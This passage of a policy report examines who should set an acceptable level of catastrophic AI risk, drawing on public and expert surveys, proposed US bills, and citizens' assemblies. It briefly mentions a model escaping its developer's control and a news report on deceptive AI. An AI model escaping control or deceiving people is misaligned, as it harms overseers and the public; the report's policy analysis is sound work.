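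But they were choosing a delay that was certain to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. That is well worth the wait if the figures are right, but no regulator could promise them. Supporting the delay also doesn't mean accepting the remaining risk, which is still 1 in 200. And the choice didn't specify who would bear the burden of waiting. A patient with an illness that AI might help to cure within ten years would lose far more from the delay than a healthy person, so agreement on how much to give up for safety has to include agreement on who gives it up.

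American surveys have mostly let people endorse competing goals without choosing between them. In RAND's survey, 78% rated oversight of the most capable AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated American leadership in AI that highly, so at least half of Americans must consider both important. Sargent and colleagues did not ask them which they would give up if oversight let China get ahead. Similarly, 67% of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 33% thought both.

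A better method is to ask people to choose between policy packages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries this way in December 2025. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random, so they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

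Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points over putting innovation first. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. This is clear evidence that people favour safety when they have to give up something for it, but the effect is modest. Proposals that put innovation first were still chosen often, and even the less popular options were rated above the middle of the scale. People seem willing to trade off these preferences.

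The countries also differed.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
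| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

These preferences did not vary with left-right ideology, which is encouraging for agreement across parties, but they did vary with social position. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety first and more about giving authority to governments. Most officials and company executives come from this group, so a limit that seems reasonable to them may be looser than the rest of the public would choose.

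Lundgren and Tallberg's results bear only indirectly on catastrophe, since none of their three settings involved the general risk of mass death from AI. A preference for "safety first" also doesn't show how much a respondent would give up for safety. She might have changed her mind if told that it would cost her country 1% of its income, or 10%.

### Whom people would trust

People who disagree about a limit may still accept one if they accept whoever sets it, as has mostly happened with American air-quality rules. The evidence that people agree on who should set limits for AI is weak. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above", ahead of the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a partnership between several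 countries, and no oversight at all.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion. Some people surely meant that, but anyone who distrusted every institution on the list would naturally have chosen it too. Bryson Gillette found that one in five Americans trust nobody for guidance on AI safety. People with no opinion may come to accept a new agency once they see it at work, but people who distrust all institutions probably won't.

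Among respondents who chose an institution or no oversight, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Those who cared most about monitoring AI were more likely to want a partnership between countries. This is surprising because most respondents also wanted America to lead, and it suggests that many Americans don't want any single body to have the technology to itself.

Governments fare better in other surveys, which asked slightly different questions. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first, national regulators second, independent scientific organizations third and the companies themselves fourth, although the low-knowledge group put the companies first. In Australia, only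 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much.

Most of these respondents want someone other than the companies to be in charge. That is some support for a public regulator, but none of these surveys tested whether they would want officials whom a president could not dismiss. Respondents who prefer "the government" to OpenAI may be thinking of an agency that answers to elected politicians. Tucker's claim that the public doesn't want unelected officials to make big choices about values remains untested for AI.

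### What specialists think about thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether specialists agree on a limit, or at least on how to find one. In September and October 2024, 166 experts scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not all of them answered every question. Most came from a network of advisers to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and other institutions.

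| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risks are unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| Expert opinion should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.63 |
| The risks people accept in everyday life should be a basis | −0.02 |
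| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rejected a single threshold, but they liked the idea of an unacceptable level of risk and wanted separate levels for separate harms, such as deaths and economic damage. This requires more decisions, because each harm needs its own number, and anyone who sets several has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a given loss of money.

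The score of −0.02 is for Chauncey Starr's method of inferring an acceptable risk from everyday risks. An average near zero can mean that most experts had no strong view or that they were evenly divided. This statement was not among the five on which they disagreed most, so indifference probably explains the score better than strong disagreement does. Existing limits in other industries and cost-benefit analysis got about the same lukewarm support as expert opinion. The experts agreed that thresholds need justification, but Schuett and colleagues conclude that there was no consensus on how to justify them.

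The experts also scored the public lowest of six groups as a source of advice, at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic institutions and 1.12 for AI companies. Some commented that ordinary people, even those most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection is fair when the question is how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it is a poor reason not to ask the public how much danger they would accept.

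Many experts outside the private sector agreed that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, meaning that a company should first decide how much risk is too much. The statement scored 0.70 among them. Experts in the private sector, which now sets the thresholds, were on average neutral, with a score of −0.08.

Nobody asked these experts for a number, and some of them doubted that thresholds suit AI at all. Schuett and colleagues admit that the survey may have made thresholds look desirable, because it never explicitly asked whether they are appropriate. A newer project, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts which risks matter most, how severe they could become and who is responsible for them, but it didn't ask how much risk to accept.

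### Whether these opinions last

Tucker wants preferences that remain stable for years, but polling on AI has a short history. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) is one of the few polls to repeat its questions over more than a few months. In October 2025 the firm surveyed 3,543 Australian adults by text message and found that 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. The share who thought that AI creates more problems than it solves rose from 57% to 65%. Opinion moved slowly and in one direction, but it has not settled.

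The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) repeated a national survey after six months and found the same leading worries: jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The second round ran from 20 to 28 January 2026, according to Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (2026). The campaign's summary claims that most Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its figure is 46%. Six months is too short to test whether a preference is stable.

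The low priority people give to AI has changed less. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that Americans worried only a little about AI and rarely picked it as a top threat to humanity's existence. In the 2026 poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but still did not put it in their top two. Some of them may feel helpless to prevent it, and others may not fully believe what they told the pollster. Either way, politicians have little reason yet to argue over the question, and voters have had little practice thinking about it.

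Whether younger or older Americans are more concerned about AI depends on the question. In 2023 YouGov found that 62% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. This doesn't necessarily mean that older people changed their minds, because the first question was about extinction and the second covered everything AI might do.

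Expert opinion has moved faster than public opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI researchers' estimates of when AI would match human performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, between surveys in 2022 and 2023 that were fourteen months apart. This is a change in belief, which can happen without a change in risk tolerance. But a policy that suited the old forecasts may not suit the new ones, so voters may come to want a different policy even if they care about the same things.

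Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences about AI to keep shifting as people experience its effects, and they compare AI to nuclear energy, where opinion has reacted strongly to prominent events. Gallup's polls showed that American opinion on nuclear energy was not settled in 2010 or in 2016, because it changed within a decade of each date.

American voters currently agree more than their representatives do. The AI Policy Institute notes that federal proposals differ on whether developers must submit their most capable models for review before release, and on whether states may regulate AI in the meantime. Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

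Elected politicians have not yet turned AI into a dispute between voters of different parties, though they could. Democrats and Republicans give nearly identical answers, but they have rarely heard their own party's leaders attack the other side's position on AI. If one party campaigned for a strict limit on catastrophic risk and the other warned that the limit would cost jobs and let China take the lead in AI, many voters would probably follow their party. Young voters, who will be voting on this issue the longest, are already more evenly divided than other voters, with only 50% preferring required review.

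## Who should set the level for AI while it is unsettled

Nobody has asked voters, in a form that a law could use, how much AI risk they would accept, but companies make that choice whenever they release a model. A government that wants to take over the choice has four main options. It can let an agency choose the acceptable level of risk now, write a level into law for an agency to enforce, leave the decision to ministers who take expert advice, or consult panels of citizens before anyone decides.

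### Delegating now

A legislature could create an AI safety agency, tell it to prevent catastrophes and let it decide how much risk to allow. Nearly everyone shares that goal, and until the legislature acts, companies decide how much risk everyone bears. In May 2024, governments at the Seoul summit set out to define the point at which AI risks become severe, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has yet published a set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

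Expert estimates give another reason to hurry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions and can revise their answers after seeing how the others answered. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, while the loosest limit in the British scheme, for workers, is 0.1% a year. If the experts are even roughly right, a regulator doesn't need to know the public's exact limit to conclude that AI exceeds it. But the study counts either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and the loss is surely much more likely.

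Raman and colleagues argue that companies should not set risk tolerances alone, and want regulators to set them. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also prefer regulators to companies. Neither group asks for officials whom a president cannot dismiss. Giving the choice to a fully independent agency applies the general case for delegation and goes further than Mashaw, who relied on voters' power to replace the president.

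Two proposals in Congress come close to delegating now. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the government to have a similar power to stop releases. Unless Congress sets a probability threshold, officials will decide how dangerous a system must be before they stop it. The president can dismiss the head of Homeland Security, so the department would not be independent in Tucker's sense.

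If policy were delegated now, the agency would have to decide for itself how much risk to accept, because the agreed goal doesn't settle that. The experts in the Delphi study judged that several risks would stay at 10% or more even after pragmatic safety measures. An agency that believed them and applied any risk limit familiar from other industries would have to halt the development of advanced AI. Yet only 21% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred a ban on more powerful AI over standards. Halting development would be one of the most controversial economic decisions in the country, and Tucker's fifth criterion bars independent agencies from making such decisions.

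Supporters of delegation can reply that companies already make this decision, since those that continue developing AI have decided that the risk is worth taking. A legislature could also delegate the power temporarily. If the agency's authority expired after three years unless legislators renewed it, deadlock would end the arrangement rather than preserve it. But this would weaken the commitment, because a company that disliked the agency could wait for its authority to expire.

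### A level written into law

Under Tucker's plan for banks, politicians decide how often a crisis is tolerable, and the agency works out what that requires. Tucker did not have AI in mind, but a legislature could similarly require that the yearly chance of one company's systems killing a million people stay below 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure). The agency would turn this limit into capability thresholds and safeguards. Koessler and colleagues also recommend starting from a risk limit, but they would have regulators choose it.

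The attraction of having legislators set the level is that they answer to voters and would choose it in public. A legislator who thought a risk of 1 in 100,000 too lax could propose 1 in a million and make her colleagues vote on it. Voters would then hear politicians argue for different levels.

The proposals now before Congress do not go this far. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model.

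Anthropic's draft specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable. A 1-in-10 chance of 51 deaths is foreseeable, and arguably so is a 1-in-10,000 chance, so judges would have to decide what probability is high enough. Tucker accepts that judges need independence to decide individual cases. But if later judges followed the first rulings, those rulings would become a rule that no legislator had voted for. The draft's definitions also deserve careful reading because the law would regulate Anthropic itself.

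According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, two companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process is running. Developers can count operations, so the limit is easy to apply. But Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it only to pick out systems that need a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds in general centre on what people can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the risk.

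A legislature could therefore set a limit on risk, which nobody can check, or a limit on computing, which is checkable but doesn't specify how much risk is allowed. Anterola and colleagues tried to connect the two for cybercrime by estimating the extra harm that a model would cause in a year. They had to start from the harm that occurs without AI, for which they cite an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024.

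Suppose a law capped the extra cybercrime from any one model at $1 billion a year, and everyone agreed that a new model would make cybercrime 0.5% worse. (Both figures are invented.)

| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Extra harm from the model | Does the model meet the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reports to the FBI) | $83 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
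| $1 trillion | $5 billion | No |

The same model is legal or illegal depending on a figure that has nothing to do with AI. Cybercrime is the easy case because it happens every day. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. A statute would also have to specify a baseline for comparing the model, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies now use different ones.

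Nuclear engineers once faced a milder version of this problem. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that some participants doubted AI could have nuclear-style limits, because it is new and has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The American nuclear goals mostly guided the regulator's other rules. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similarly modest role for risk limits in AI. Exceeding a limit might require a company to notify the regulator or run more tests, without automatically stopping the model.

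Given that reply, a stated risk level could still guide the agency, but it could not yet be strictly enforced. A legislature could use the level to tell the agency how cautious to be when it sets capability thresholds, and require it to publish its reasoning. Voters would then have something definite to object to. But no court could yet determine whether a company had kept the risk within 1 in 100,000, and the legislature could not easily tell whether the agency's thresholds met that level.

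### Experts advise and ministers decide

Tucker's view that expertise justifies only an advisory role suggests a simpler arrangement. A panel of scientists would publish its estimate of the danger, and an elected minister would decide whether to accept that danger. Tucker's argument is about expertise in general, and this report applies it to AI.

The United Nations already has an advisory panel of this kind, with forty experts. According to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the panel warned in its preliminary findings of July 2026 that scientists cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm if its abilities keep growing. Governments have to decide what to do without that guarantee.

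Alesina and Tabellini favour leaving decisions to politicians when preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable. Both conditions hold for AI, so their work supports letting politicians set the level. A minister can tighten a limit after an accident, or relax it when a useful medicine depends on a new system, without waiting for a new law. Voters who dislike the result know the minister is responsible.

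Advice can also lead to legislation quickly. California's governor asked a group of experts for recommendations in 2024. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. But the law sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe, so even a legislature with good advice may avoid the hardest decision, how much risk to accept.

The main objection to having a minister set the level is the commitment problem, which is that a minister may give way when an election is near. Advisers also depend on others for their facts. According to Infostart, the UN panel found that existing safety tools often rely on test data that the companies publish themselves. And voters may not want a politician to decide. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry to deal with AI guardrails.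 But respondents may have been thinking of the technical work rather than how much danger to accept.

Ministers find it harder to ignore advice if they must do so openly. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, an independent committee recommends a cap on emissions for each five-year period, and the government has to publish its reasons if it sets a different one. An AI committee could work the same way if the law also let it inspect models and demand companies' test results. Fear of embarrassment would deter some ministers, but one who thought the benefits outweighed the embarrassment could still reject the advice. Voters could punish him only afterwards, which is a serious weakness when the harm may be permanent.

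### Asking citizens first

Polls are a poor way to find out how much risk people would accept. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that they indicate only broadly how the public may judge different proposals. Deliberative panels may do better. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, writes that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh tradeoffs. She helps run such exercises at Stanford University, so she has seen many of them but is not a neutral judge.

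Companies and governments have already consulted people about AI in this way, or in looser ones.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | What would make AI safe for the public |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model to follow |
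| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | People from several countries | AI chatbots and agents |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 people | Fraudulent online adverts made with AI |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 citizens | AI in society |
| Edinburgh, 2026 | 99 stakeholders | Skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight |

As far as the organizers' accounts show, none of these exercises asked for or produced an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. The closest was the exercise with OpenAI, described in Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The organizers asked participants what they most wanted from efforts to make AI safe, and had them choose between pairs of answers. The most popular answer was that people should fully understand these systems, and the least popular was to get rid of regulations and let AI run wild. A ranking like this shows which worries come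 first, but not how much risk people would accept. The organizers also removed statements they could not act on, including the only answer that would have reduced the risk to zero, which was that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all.

Taiwan's method would be better for choosing a level. Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, says that organizers texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. The participants talked online in groups of ten, and each group had to find something that everyone could live with. Tang points out that this rule eliminates drastic proposals. If ten people each had a range of acceptable risk, the rule would lead them to any overlap. But one member who accepted no risk could prevent the group from choosing any level.

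The Swiss assembly was smaller but had more time. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the assembly produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 residents. The 40 members, whom the organizers picked from survey respondents who had expressed interest, met over two weekends (EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*). Edinburgh's event was a one-day meeting of people with a stake in the subject, and its report backs a proper citizens' assembly on AI (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

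These exercises also had little power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale that starts with the authority deciding alone. At higher levels, a panel informs the authority, writes decisions that take effect unless the authority vetoes them, or makes binding decisions. Anthropic's exercise informed the company, which used one clause from it to train a model it released. A panel on risk levels would need more power to replace a company's judgement.

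Two proposals from 2026 would go much further. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out a plan in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and would have a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would lead up to a global assembly that could change or replace the draft.

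Landemore, a political theorist, admits that the quick version would have limited legitimacy. Chatbot users may not represent humanity, and she cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared. The companies would also control the models that summarized the answers. She defends the quick version by noting that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them, but this defence works only if the first draft leaves time for a correction.

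In September 2026, Landemore and Tang called for a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only together. Each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay, so the hunters need assurance rather than force. Outside evaluators can provide some assurance, but Landemore and Tang argue that a rival government won't trust evaluators that the companies hire and that judge by the companies' own thresholds.

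The online essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* makes a narrower proposal. Assemblies would say how much risk society is prepared to bear, a question that needs little technical knowledge, and later review whether institutions respected their answer. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. In an emergency, officials would act quickly, within limits an assembly had approved beforehand.

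Frazier (2026) proposes a similar division of work in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then select three documents of principles for AI models from a pool of submissions. A government technical centre would analyse the submissions but not choose among them. Companies that refused to use one of the three documents would lose federal contracts. Citizens could select a risk level by the same method, though Frazier doesn't propose this.

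A panel's choice would still fall well short of public agreement. If 40 members split 60 to 40 in favour of some limit, the margin of error is about

2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40) = 0.15

so the share of the whole public that would agree after the same process could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. With 447 members the range would narrow to about 55% to 65%. Both figures assume a truly random sample, and people who agree to give up two weekends are not quite that.

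The people who write the briefing also have a lot of influence. A panel might choose a strict limit if told it would delay new medicines by two years, but not if told ten. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that researchers should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics than to temporary assemblies. Parties and campaign groups can undo an assembly's work after it disbands.

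Organizers could deal with the briefing problem by running several panels with different briefings. If they all chose similar levels, the result would not depend on one set of estimates. A legislature could deal with the lasting groups by debating the panels' choice and voting on it. The panels' choice would give the legislature a number to start from, but neither the panels nor the debate would be quick.

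### Whose agreement counts

People who discuss these four options usually assume that one country decides for itself. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear rules set one limit for the risk to people within 1 mile of a plant and another for people within 50 miles, but an AI system can do harm anywhere. If the United States chose a limit for its own companies, about 96% of the people exposed to the risk would live in other countries and have no vote.

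Separate national limits don't solve this. Suppose three countries each allow their companies to create a yearly chance of a global catastrophe. The first allows 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 100,000 and the third 1 in a million. Everyone then lives with a total risk of slightly more than 1 in 1,000. The least cautious country has in effect chosen this level for all three, and the people of the most cautious country face about 1,000 times the risk they accepted.

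Giving every country a veto would reverse the problem, because the most cautious country could then stop all the others. Who benefits from AI would also affect which limit people prefer. According to Infostart, the UN panel found that many countries cannot develop or even obtain modern AI systems. People there share the danger of a catastrophe and may get fewer of the benefits, so they have reason to prefer a stricter limit. But they may also gain more from cheap medical advice than people who already have doctors.

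Agreement between countries has so far been about the goal. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories around the world want clear thresholds for risks that everyone finds unacceptable. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants international talks to include deliberation by ordinary people. Neither has yet produced a level. Landemore's plan would at least report results by region, so that a worldwide average did not hide disagreement.

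People who are not yet born cannot agree to a level of risk, but a catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent them from ever living. At today's rate, about 13 billion people will be born over the next century, compared with 8 billion alive now. Counting them equally would raise the toll from 8 billion to 21 billion and divide the tolerable probability by about 2.6. Counting people born in later centuries would lower it further, and there is no obvious point at which to stop counting.

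Future people would also be more patient. A ten-year delay in a cure may kill someone who is ill today but would hardly affect someone born in 2080. Both considerations favour more caution than living voters might choose for themselves.

The settled-preferences condition can include the unborn only through living people who care about them. This is a limitation of the principle, but an agency that claimed to speak for future generations could justify almost any restriction, and nobody could contradict it. It is safer to ask a legislature or a panel how to weigh the interests of future generations, for example whether permanent harms should have a stricter limit than harms from which society can recover.

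### What divides the four options

The choice between them depends partly on what the principle requires the public to agree on. If agreement on the goal is enough, a legislature can delegate now. If the public must also agree on the level, someone has to build that agreement first, and a vote in the legislature may not be enough. If people must also agree on what to give up to reach that level, no country is close. Tucker's criteria seem to require the legislature to set at least the level, because otherwise the agency makes the main value judgment.

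Tucker justifies the requirement by predicting that people will lose trust in government if officials they cannot remove make such choices. Researchers could test this by showing people the same AI risk limit and randomly varying whether it is attributed to Congress, a minister, a citizens' panel or an agency with protected officials. If people who wanted a different limit accepted the agency's as readily as Congress's, the case for waiting would be much weaker.

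People also disagree about whether a level set by companies is any more legitimate than one set by an agency without a clear mandate. Those who prefer to wait can argue that a company's decision leaves the public free to decide later, whereas an agency acts with the authority of the state and may be hard to abolish. This argument is reasonable for ordinary products but much weaker for a catastrophe, which would permanently remove the chance to decide. Companies also gain from loose limits in a way that officials normally don't. Evidence that an agency had become too close to the industry, or had set looser limits than careful companies set for themselves, would favour leaving the level to companies. Evidence that companies relaxed their limits whenever a rival moved ahead would favour having an agency act before the public agrees.

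Agreement may not form in time. The American nuclear regulator took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals. According to Infostart, the UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, which would mean at least 12 doublings in seven years. Experts would have to revise the capability thresholds as the technology improved, but the level of acceptable risk could stay the same unless people's view of the benefits or harms changed.

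Public attention to AI is rising. In a June 2026 poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. After the November elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two questions are different, and Landes notes that local votes on data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the change is weak evidence of growing concern about catastrophic risk.

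Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take. If the parties start arguing about how strict AI limits should be, repeated surveys asking the same question about levels could show whether opinion stays stable or splits. Panels could give an earlier sign. If several panels, in different countries and with different briefings, chose levels within a factor of ten of one another, there would be good reason to wait a year or two for a legislature to act. If their choices differed by a factor of thousands, waiting would probably not produce agreement, and the practical question would be who should decide without it.
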